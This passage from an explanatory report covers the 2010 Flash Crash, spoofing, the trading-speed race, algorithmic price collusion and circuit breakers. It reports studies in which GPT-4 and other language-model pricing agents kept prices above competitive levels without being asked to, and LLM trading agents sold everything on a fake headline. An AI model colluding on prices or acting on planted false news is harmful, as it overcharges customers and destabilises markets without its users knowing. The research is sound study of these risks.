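The 5% figure is less persuasive. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled, its share would drop from 9% to 4.5% even though it was working as designed. More importantly, a share of total volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when much of that volume is the same contracts going back and forth. High-frequency traders bought and sold in nearly equal amounts, while the program only sold. It sold 35,000 contracts before the low point, about as many as the entire 30,000-contract gap between fundamental sellers and buyers, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same minutes.

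People also disagreed about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only placed offers and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, it could hardly have pushed the price down by itself. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite evidence that half the program's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

That evidence comes from the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who put more weight on the connection between markets. In another paper called *The Flash Crash* (2019), they suggest that arbitrage between the E-mini and other markets broke down, so the seller had to rely on whoever was buying E-minis in Chicago, even if there were willing buyers of shares in the same 500 companies elsewhere. They call their evidence "suggestive". In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen compares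 early signs of trouble to the faint first waves of an earthquake and argues that somebody should watch cross-market arbitrage more closely.

This seems to contradict the joint report, in which arbitrageurs spread the crash by selling shares, but both can be true if the arbitrageurs did so at first and stopped as trading became more chaotic. It also complicates the idea that coupling is simply dangerous. While the connection between the markets worked, it spread the damage to shares but also brought in more buyers to absorb the sale. When it broke, only the E-mini's own buyers were left to absorb it.

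The sell program was probably the trigger, but the thin order book and the reactions of other programs did much to turn a large sale into a crash. The same program might have attracted little attention on a calmer day.

### Would a manipulator have been a controller?

Five years later, the CFTC (2015) accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. If an order book fills with offers to sell, people and programs may expect the price to fall and sell before it does. The spoofer can then buy at the lower price and cancel the fake orders.

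According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), Sarao had programmers build a tool that placed four to six very large sell orders, usually at least three ticks above the best price on offer. When the market moved, the tool moved the orders with it, typically within half a second, so almost none executed. Sarao wrote in an email to one programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down.

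Sarao used the tool for nearly four and a half hours on the day of the crash. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that the tool modified its orders more than 81,000 times that day, and that only 81 contracts from those orders traded. The orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book. Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the book. He agreed to pay more than $38 million and pleaded guilty to one count each of spoofing and wire fraud.

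The financial economist Terence Hendershott, in a declaration quoted in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* on the commentary site FindKnowDo, also concluded that Sarao's orders had contributed to the imbalance that preceded the crash. FindKnowDo objected in *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* that Sarao's conduct on 6 May was not the cause, because he had done the same thing thousands of times.

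The objection is a little overstated, because a push that does nothing on most days can matter when the gain is already close to 1. Still, the court's figures suggest a small effect. Sarao switched the tool on 3,653 times over several years, and while it was on, the E-mini fell by slightly more than one tick on average. The 3% fall between 2:41 and 2:44 was more than 100 ticks. The settlement is also weak evidence of what caused the crash, since Sarao had good reason to admit whatever the CFTC needed. CME Group (2015) responded to his arrest by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash.

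Even if Sarao's orders mattered more than this, he was not a controller, because he could neither direct the other traders nor stop them. The E-mini kept falling for more than five minutes after he cancelled the tool's orders at 2:40. There is also no sign that he wanted a crash, and his method depended on small price swings that he could trade on repeatedly. At most he was one of the triggers. The mutual fund company was in a similar position, since it could have switched off its own program but couldn't have made anyone else buy.

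The exchange interrupted the fall in the E-mini, so it isn't quite right that no participant could stop the crash alone. The share markets fit the definition better, because the same shares traded on many exchanges and no exchange could halt trading on all the others.

### Simulated crashes with language-model traders

Some traders now let agents run by language models trade their money. The broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, though this count doesn't show how much money they control. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how such agents might affect a crash. They recorded how three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, traded a single position. They then filled a simulated market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions.

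In one test, the market suffered a shock the size of the 2010 crash. The price fell 9.2% without the agents and 17.3% with 400 agents that sold when prices fell. In another, the agents read a fake headline. All three models responded by selling everything they held, and with 400 agents the market crashed in every run. The models also sold everything after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cost shareholders of Emulex, a technology company, $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

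None of the 300 runs with a fake headline triggered the trading pause that US exchanges now apply to large companies' shares. Both effects disappeared when Wang and Saxena added strict loss limits outside the language model and an automatic freeze that didn't wait for the model's answer.

The first half of the experiment is more reliable than the second. The researchers directly observed three different models selling a whole position because of one false headline, which is worrying. The crashes follow largely from how the simulation was set up. If 400 agents make the same decision and each sells its entire position in one order, the price will collapse unless the simulated market is very deep, and the researchers choose how deep it is. They repeated the tests of their safeguards under 15 different settings, which makes those results less likely to depend on one lucky choice. But real agents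 would have different owners, instructions and positions, and many would read the headline at different times.

A greater variety of models might help, although Wang and Saxena cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which more capable models acted more alike. Wang and Saxena also examined 15 published designs for trading agents, seven of which came with code. None of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model, but it also had no way to send orders to a real market, so it is weak evidence about products in use, which may have better safeguards.

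Other simulations require similar care. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that let trading agents act and measured the results. Only 47 reported trading costs, and only 47 explained when and at what price orders would execute. On 6 May there was often nobody willing to buy at the last quoted price, so a simulated agent that can always sell at that price will look safe in a crash that would have ruined it in reality.

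A language model that needs several seconds to answer would also be slower than the trading programs of 2010, and could have made only a few decisions during the fourteen seconds of hot-potato trading. Agents like those in Wang and Saxena's simulation would be more likely to join the slower selling of individual shares, where the worst trades of the crash were spread over twenty minutes.

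## The race for trading speed, which no firm could leave

Trading programs were already fast in 2010 because their owners had spent years trying to react a few thousandths of a second before their rivals. The race continued after the Flash Crash. It was a different kind of failure, in which each firm kept buying faster equipment because the others did, but nothing collapsed. Investors seem to have covered the cost through slightly worse prices.

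### A trade between Chicago and New York

Latency is the delay between an event and a response to it. Latency arbitrage means trading on an out-of-date price before the person who quoted it can change it.

Suppose a market maker in New York is offering to sell 10,000 shares of SPY, the fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini, at $110.01. In Chicago, the E-mini jumps one point. A share of SPY costs about a tenth of the index, so it is now worth about $110.10, and the market maker's offer is too low. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while a rival sends an order to accept it. If the rival's order arrives first, the rival buys the shares at $110.01, sells them at $110.10 and makes $900. The market maker loses the same amount.

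Both firms saw the same public price in Chicago, and the $900 goes to whichever firm's message reaches the New York exchange first.

This made small differences in speed worth a lot of money. In *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, Romero (2015) describes a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York, privately built in 2010, that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. Microwave links then cut it to less than 9, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. Another company planned to spend $300 million on a transatlantic cable that would save 5 milliseconds.

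Having the fastest connection doesn't protect a market maker from losing money on outdated offers. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the problem to exchanges processing messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose six equally fast firms see the E-mini move at the same instant. One is a market maker trying to cancel its offer, and the other five try to accept it. The market maker has only a one in six chance of being first. To recover these losses, market makers widen the spread, the gap between the price at which they buy and the price at which they sell.

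### Why every firm kept paying

Budish, Cramton and Shim measured how long the prices of the E-mini and SPY stayed far enough out of line for a trader to profit. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, halving about every 19 months. But the median profit per opportunity hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per E-mini contract, and the number of opportunities depended mostly on how much prices were moving. Competition had made firms much faster without reducing the profit available. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill quote the 2015 paper's estimate that trading on the price gaps between these two investments was worth about $75 million a year.

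*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. Suppose two firms compete for stale quotes worth $10 million a year, and faster equipment costs $3 million a year. If the firms are equally fast, they split the $10 million, but if only one is fast, it takes all of it. In the table, the first figure is Firm A's annual profit and the second is Firm B's.

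| | Firm B stays slow | Firm B buys speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm A stays slow** | $5m, $5m | $0, $7m |
| **Firm A buys speed** | $7m, $0 | $2m, $2m |

If Firm B stays slow, Firm A can raise its profit from $5 million to $7 million by buying faster equipment. If Firm B buys the equipment, Firm A has to do the same or earn nothing. Firm B faces the same choice, so both buy it and earn $2 million each instead of $5 million.

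More generally, let the prize be *P* and the cost of speed *c*. Against a slow rival, buying speed pays if *P* − *c* is more than *P*/2. Against a fast rival, it pays if *P*/2 − *c* is more than 0. Both conditions simplify to *c* < *P*/2. If the equipment cost $6 million, neither firm would buy it.

Other firms can enter. With three fast firms, each makes a profit of about $330,000 a year, and together they spend $9 million a year competing for $10 million. A fourth firm would lose money. In Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, firms enter until their total spending on speed equals the prize, which investors ultimately pay for through wider spreads.

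The race escalates because buying speed gives a firm an advantage only until the others catch up, and then they all have the same reason to buy the next improvement. The gain is at least one, because each firm's upgrade sets off at least one more, although each round takes months or years instead of milliseconds. A firm can leave by closing its fast-trading business, but the others will continue the race. People often describe competition among AI laboratories in the same way, though the prize there is much harder to measure.

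### What the losers' messages showed

For years it was hard to tell how common these races were. The usual records show only the winner, because a message that arrives too late doesn't change the order book. As NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains, this makes it hard to know that a race took place.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, got around this by using records that included failed attempts. They used the British regulator's legal powers to obtain all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. When several firms tried to accept or cancel the same quote at almost the same moment, the researchers could see which firm succeeded and which failed.

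Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). These margins were so small that in about 4% of races, slight randomness in the exchange's computers let a message win even though it had reached the exchange after the first loser's. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

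The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money when measured one second later. Six firms took part in so many races that they accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. The same six did about 80% of the buying and selling against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so on balance money went from slower traders to the fastest.

Aquilina and colleagues put the total cost at 0.42 basis points of the total value traded. A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, so that is 42p on a trade of £10,000. If only trades outside the races bear the cost, it is 0.53 basis points. Investors were paying spreads of just over 3 basis points, and the researchers estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They put the sums at stake across the world's share markets at around $5 billion a year.

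The count of races is convincing because it comes from the exchange's records. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks of London data to exchanges with different rules and traders. The 17% figure also assumes that market makers would pass on everything they saved. Budish had already proposed a remedy for the problem, which is a reason to read the larger estimates with some care. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) measured Chicago futures trading and found transactions a few microseconds apart. It treats races as the leading explanation, but the public data it used leave out failed messages.

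### The case for fast trading

Defenders of high-frequency trading say that it makes markets more efficient and easier for investors to trade in. They have good evidence that automation helped. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading had narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Aquilina and colleagues accept that replacing human traders with electronic ones clearly lowered costs.

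But most of that fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when the race had barely started. This suggests that investors gained much more from computers replacing people than from fast computers replacing slightly slower ones. The timing isn't conclusive, since costs that have already fallen a long way can't keep falling at the same rate.

Speed can also help investors directly, because a market maker who can update a quote quickly takes less risk by offering it. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises work by Menkveld and Zoican showing that a faster exchange lets market makers replace stale quotes sooner but also exposes them to more sniping. Spreads widen only if news arrives often compared with orders from ordinary investors.

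The London data show that latency arbitrage is widespread, contrary to a lobbyist for high-frequency traders who once said that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". But a cost of half a basis point does not fit well with the popular claim that the market is rigged. The race looks more like a small, permanent tax, much of which pays for cables and microwave towers.

### Crashes too fast for people

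A more alarming claim is that trading has become too fast for people to intervene. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, about 12 per trading day.

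The draft of that paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), compares these events with human reactions. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, while some of the crashes were over in 25 milliseconds. The draft also notes that financial markets "have no real-time controller". At timescales below about a second, the mix of large and small events changed, which the researchers took as a sign that humans were no longer taking part and programs were trading only with one another.

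They explain this with a model of crowding. Each program checks whether the last *m* price changes were up or down and chooses a strategy based on that pattern. The model has 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. If the programs look back ten steps, there are 2,048, and 100 programs will rarely choose the same one. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they may look back only three steps. That leaves 16 strategies, with about six programs using each. Programs that share a strategy buy or sell together without communicating, as the quant funds did in 2007. Doubling the number of programs doubles the typical size of price swings in the crowded market, but increases it by only about 40% in the uncrowded one.

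In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blame the crashes on US rules about where orders must go. Suppose buyers on exchanges A and B are both offering $20.00 for 100 shares. The other buyers on A are offering less, down to $19.60, while B has buyers for thousands of shares at $19.99. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a trader in a hurry can sell 100 shares on B and send everything else to A as an intermarket sweep order, which A carries out without checking prices elsewhere. The price on A drops 2%, even though B still has plenty of buyers at $19.99.

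Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of these small crashes and spikes from four volatile months. They attributed 68% to sweep orders and 5% to exchanges automatically passing orders on, and they could not classify the rest. In one case, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and then recovered immediately. The last 57 of the 58 trades were marked as sweep orders.

Johnson and colleagues had argued that a rule about crashes couldn't be responsible, because upward spikes were about as common. But a sweep order to buy can push a price up just as easily, so this doesn't answer Golub and colleagues. Still, the marking on a trade shows only how somebody sent it, so several programs could have been reacting to each other with sweep orders.

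Later evidence mostly favours the simpler explanation. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of cases. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared several years of US trading and concluded that the availability of buyers and sellers played the dominant role. Many of these events probably happened when one large order hit a thin order book, with no feedback loop. Johnson and colleagues were right that nobody could have stepped in while the events happened, but the case that crowds of programs caused most of them is weak.

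### Removing the prize for being first

Budish, Cramton and Shim want exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them all together at a single price. This would make a small lead in speed much less useful. *Libra* (2019) works out the odds for two traders, one of whom is slower by a time *d*. If the auctions are *L* apart and chance decides between orders in the same batch, the slower trader wins with probability

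½ × (*L* − *d*)/*L*

In continuous trading, a trader one millisecond slower than a rival would always lose. The slower trader would win 25% of the time with auctions every 2 milliseconds, 33% with auctions every 3 milliseconds, and almost 50% with auctions every 100 milliseconds.

The auction also makes the fast firms compete on price. In the SPY example, suppose the market maker fails to cancel the offer at $110.01 before the auction. Two rivals each want all 10,000 shares, which are worth $110.10, so they bid against each other until the price is close to $110.10. The market maker receives nearly the full value, so firms gain very little by being fast. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that market makers would then offer more shares, which should make small crashes less likely.

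That prediction remains largely untested. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), no major exchange had adopted frequent batch auctions, though some had tried related ideas. One likely reason is that an exchange that ended the race would lose some of its own income. Budish, Lee and Shim argue that exchanges compete hard on trading fees and make their money by selling speed, such as faster data and space for traders' computers next to the exchange's own.

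Speed bumps, which are deliberate delays, have made more progress. They work only if they delay some messages more than others, because equal delays leave the order of arrival unchanged. IEX, a US exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. Meanwhile, its software tracks prices on other exchanges and can update stale quotes before the fast traders' orders arrive.

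A laboratory experiment suggests that such delays weaken the race without ending it. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), participants who could pay for faster trading spent only about 20% less when the delay was asymmetric. A delay that applied to everyone did not change their spending.

IEX has run its share exchange since 2016. By the third quarter of 2026 it handled just over 4% of all US share trading, or about 8.5% of trading on exchanges, according to OCC (2026), which clears US options trades. It then extended its delay to options. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trader and market maker, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the SEC's approval. Citadel's lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The delay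 does protect market makers, who fit that description, but investors who trade with them may benefit too, and the SEC had found that investors don't typically trade in microseconds. The court rejected the challenge in May 2026, as Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026) reports, and the new exchange opened in October.

After ten years, a speed bump has proved workable and attracted a modest share of trading. It protects quotes only on the exchange that uses it, so firms still need fast equipment for all the others. The SEC is better placed to change the rules for every US exchange, which makes the race easier to control than it looks from the payoff table alone, but regulators have not agreed on what to do. In November 2026, Options Xchange Group (2026) announced plans for two more options exchanges. One will use price/time priority, which rewards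 the earliest order at each price, and the company is aiming it at traders who want "deterministic, low-latency execution".

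## Pricing and trading programs that learn to collude without agreeing to

Investors keep paying for the speed race through slightly wider spreads. Shoppers can also lose money without noticing when sellers let learning programs set their prices. In simulations, such programs often settle on high prices and stay there, although nobody programmed them to cooperate and they cannot communicate with each other. The 2007 crash ended within days and the 2010 crash within minutes, but these high prices can last as long as the programs run.

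### Learning a price by trial and error

The standard demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulates a market with two sellers. Their products are similar and cost $1 each to make. In every round, both sellers set their prices simultaneously, and each customer buys from one seller or neither.

The competitive price in this market is about $1.47. At that price, neither seller could earn more in the round by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, which earns the most for the two sellers combined, is about $1.93. With 100 potential customers, the profits per round are as follows.

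| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| Both charge $1.93 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.93 | $41.2 | $20.0 |

The sellers do well at $1.93, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. The cut to $1.66 gains Seller A more than $7 in that round. If the other seller retaliates and both prices fall to $1.47, the cut costs Seller A more than $11 in every later round. A cartel survives when its members expect this kind of retaliation, which economists call punishment.

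The programs were given none of this information. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from experience. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it might face and a column for every action it might take. Each cell holds an estimate of the present and future profit from taking that action in that situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

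After each round the program updates one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets the weight given to the latest experience, and δ sets the weight given to future profit. Calvano and colleagues used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 in their main experiment. With those values, if the old estimate is 500, the round earns $30 and the best cell in the next row holds 520, the new estimate is 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 520) = 503.6. Early on, the program picks prices at random so that it tries them all. Over time, it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

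Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They measured the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured, where 0% is the competitive outcome and 100% is a perfect monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs captured 70% to 90%. When two competing programs settled on the same steady price, it was most often $1.78. In the main experiment, two sellers captured 85%, three 64% and four 56%.

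High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn. To test this, the researchers waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to undercut the other for one round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. Both programs had been charging $1.78, and the other program dropped its price to about $1.54 whether the first cut was large or small. This retaliation made the first cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

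A further test supports this reading. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore can't retaliate, priced close to the competitive level. So did programs that gave little weight to future profit.

This feedback loop has a gain below 1, so it weakens disturbances. That hurts customers here, because the disturbance is a price cut and the programs have learned to undo it.

### Traders that hold back

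Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning programs into a simulated financial market. The programs are given an asset's true value, while other traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price. If the programs buy heavily, the price jumps toward the true value and their profit shrinks. They would all earn more if each traded less, but any one of them could gain by trading more while the others traded less.

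The programs learned to hold back from aggressive trading in two ways. The first resembles the punishment in Calvano and colleagues' market. After a moderate price move, the programs trade cautiously again. After a large move, which suggests that one of them traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while. This works only if the programs can infer from prices what the others did, so it fails when there is a lot of random trading.

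Dou and colleagues call the second route "artificial stupidity". Suppose a bold trade earns $60 or loses $40 with equal probability, an average gain of $10, and a cautious trade always earns $8. A program that tries the bold trade and wins will repeat it, and its estimate of the trade's value will fall to about $10. A program that tries it and loses will record a very low estimate and rarely try it again, so the estimate is rarely corrected. When every program undervalues the bold trade in this way, they all trade cautiously and all profit from it.

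Random trading strengthens the second route and weakens the first, so a regulator could suppress one while encouraging the other. Both routes do much the same harm by making prices less informative and trading harder for other investors.

Whether the second route counts as collusion depends on the definition. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that neither route is collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none. Brown has a point about the word, but the investors on the other side of these trades lose money regardless of the label.

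Programs can arrive at high prices even without a threat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies much simpler programs that estimate demand from past sales and then set the price that looks most profitable. Calvano and colleagues had noted that a program like this, if it ignores its competitors, may conclude that customers care less about price than they really do, and so charge too much. In the 2026 paper, the firms experiment independently, yet their prices begin to move together and end up above the competitive level.

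Financial markets may be less stable than these simulations. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Dou and colleagues found in 2026 that trading programs can also learn to ride a price bubble together, which destabilizes prices.

### The objection about time

Q-learning is slow. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. If each seller changed its price every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and no firm would wait that long while its program charged random prices.

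Calvano and colleagues had partial answers to the concern that the programs learn slowly. Profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and a firm can train its program in a simulation before using it. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the share of extra profit they captured fell from 85% to about 20%, because the programs had mostly learned how to deal with one particular rival. They adapted to the new one in less than a tenth of the original time, though to a somewhat lower level of profit. A market that completes a round every second also gets through 850,000 rounds in ten days.

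Language models largely remove the objection, because they arrive already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into almost the same market for 300 rounds, or about ten months at one price a day. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was a program. Prices still rose above the competitive level. The paper's 2026 revision reports that the result also holds for GPT-5.2.

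Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version ended with a warning not to undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Agents given the warning set much higher prices and earned profits close to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues also edited the plans that the agents wrote for themselves. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the round again. The agent then charged about 4 cents more on a product that cost $1 to make, so concern about price wars did raise prices modestly. The evidence of actual retaliation is weaker. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, when one agent cut its price by $1, the other cut its own by about 10 cents on average in the next round, which would deter few sellers.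 The agents may have kept prices high because they expected much stronger retaliation than they would have faced.

The effect also depends on the model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. Under the first instructions, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but rarely reached the monopoly level. Under the second, they averaged slightly below the competitive price. The old objection that collusion takes too long no longer holds. A better objection now is that the result depends on the firm's choice of model and the wording of the instructions, and comes from a market much simpler than any real one.

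### Petrol stations in Germany

Real markets are harder to study because firms seldom disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, whose prices are public, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software that learns from past sales became widely available in Germany in 2017, but nobody outside the industry knew which stations had bought it.

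Two of the researchers explain the method in an article with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They tracked how often each station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, which fits the timing of the software's release.

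Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager who expects a good year may be more willing to buy it, and that station's margins would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that headquarters was encouraging adoption, a decision that has little to do with conditions at any one station.

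By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. A margin is the gap between the price and the station's costs, so a station that had made 8 cents a litre would make 9.2 cents, and the pump price would rise by a much smaller percentage. The effect was much weaker at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did.

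That pattern is the best evidence that the software weakened competition. If it only helped stations predict demand, a station with no rivals should have gained as much. Estimates of the rise have varied, though. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues put it at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software, and found no change where only one did.

Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station adopted a pricing program, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because fast reactions were one of the signs they used to identify adopters. But the stations did not become more likely to follow a price rise, as they would have if their programs had simply reacted faster to everything. The researchers stress that they have no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any firm.

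If margins stay flat when only one of two stations adopts the software, then one station can hold prices down by itself by keeping its old methods. The petrol market therefore falls short of a full loss of control, as the Amazon booksellers did. But the stations have no reason to stop, since the high prices cost them nothing and the drivers who pay have no say in the software.

### The missing agreement

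Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies to agreements, so a firm that watches its competitors' public prices and decides by itself to charge more does not break it. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most countries, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law.

Courts have looked for messages and meetings as evidence of collusion because high prices have many innocent causes, and when people set prices, nobody can inspect the rule in their heads. Programs that learn to collude by trial and error leave no such evidence.

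US enforcement in 2025 and 2026 has focused on a different arrangement, in which competitors feed private data into shared software. The leading case concerns RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, accepting a court-appointed monitor and agreeing to use only rental data at least twelve months old. It also agreed not to report rental prices for any area smaller than a state.

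*Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, who leads US criminal antitrust enforcement, explained the department's thinking. Lawyers picture such a case as a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Prosecutors also need a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers. US courts have split on such claims. In December 2024 a court in Seattle let a claim against another property software company, Yardi, go ahead. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel prices, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged a rim.

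Glad argued that a language model could be the hub if competitors knowingly fed it confidential data, and warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning goes further than the case law. No court has tested criminal charges over pricing algorithms, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*. A 2015 prosecution ended in a plea deal, and in the housing cases the Justice Department considered criminal charges but brought civil ones.

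None of this would apply to the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each had its own program and used only public prices, so there was no hub, and RealPage's restrictions on private data would have had no effect. Even a careful merchant might not realise there was a problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't.

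Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators test the programs in a simulated market, since a court can order a firm to hand one over. A program that answered every price cut with a price war would stand out. This is an advantage over investigating people, but their own results show that much of what a program learns is specific to its rival, so it may look competitive against a test opponent and still keep prices high against the real one. The test would also miss programs that overcharge through "artificial stupidity", because they don't rely on the threat of a price war.

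Garra tried remedies that don't require anyone to prove an agreement. Adding a warning to the agents' instructions lowered prices but left many above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, with larger deductions for larger overcharges, brought prices close to that level. A court doing the same would have to work out what the competitive price should have been, which is much harder for a real petrol station than in a simulation. The strongest remedy was adding a third seller that set its prices at random. This pushed prices below the competitive level for a market that includes such a seller.

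## The brakes that markets built, and how well they work

Regulators have few tools against high prices that arise without an agreement between sellers. They have many more against sudden failures, because exchanges and regulators have added safeguards after most big market accidents since 1987. Some stop all trading, and others limit the orders a single broker can send to an exchange. These safeguards don't give the market a controller, but several have been tested in real emergencies.

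### Halting the whole market

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or slows activity automatically once a measured quantity crosses a set limit. The US market-wide version compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

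The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts how the exchanges arrived at these numbers by trial and error. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%. A year later the exchanges adopted halts for falls of 250 and 400 points, which were then 12% and 19%. They later raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but share prices rose faster. When the breaker first tripped, on 27 October 1997, 350 points was only 4.54% of the Dow. Trading resumed after half an hour, but the Dow dropped another 200 points and hit the second limit, which closed the market for the day.

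The exchanges decided that the limits had been too low and raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too high in the Flash Crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% without tripping the market-wide breaker. The current limits, set in 2012, are roughly a compromise. None tripped until March 2020, when the pandemic sent prices down and the 7% limit tripped four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
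| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked well mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every company in the index resumed trading within 15 minutes of each halt's end. The main gap was at CME Group's futures exchange, which doesn't receive the data feed that carries the halt message. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and manually halted trading about a minute late. Around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

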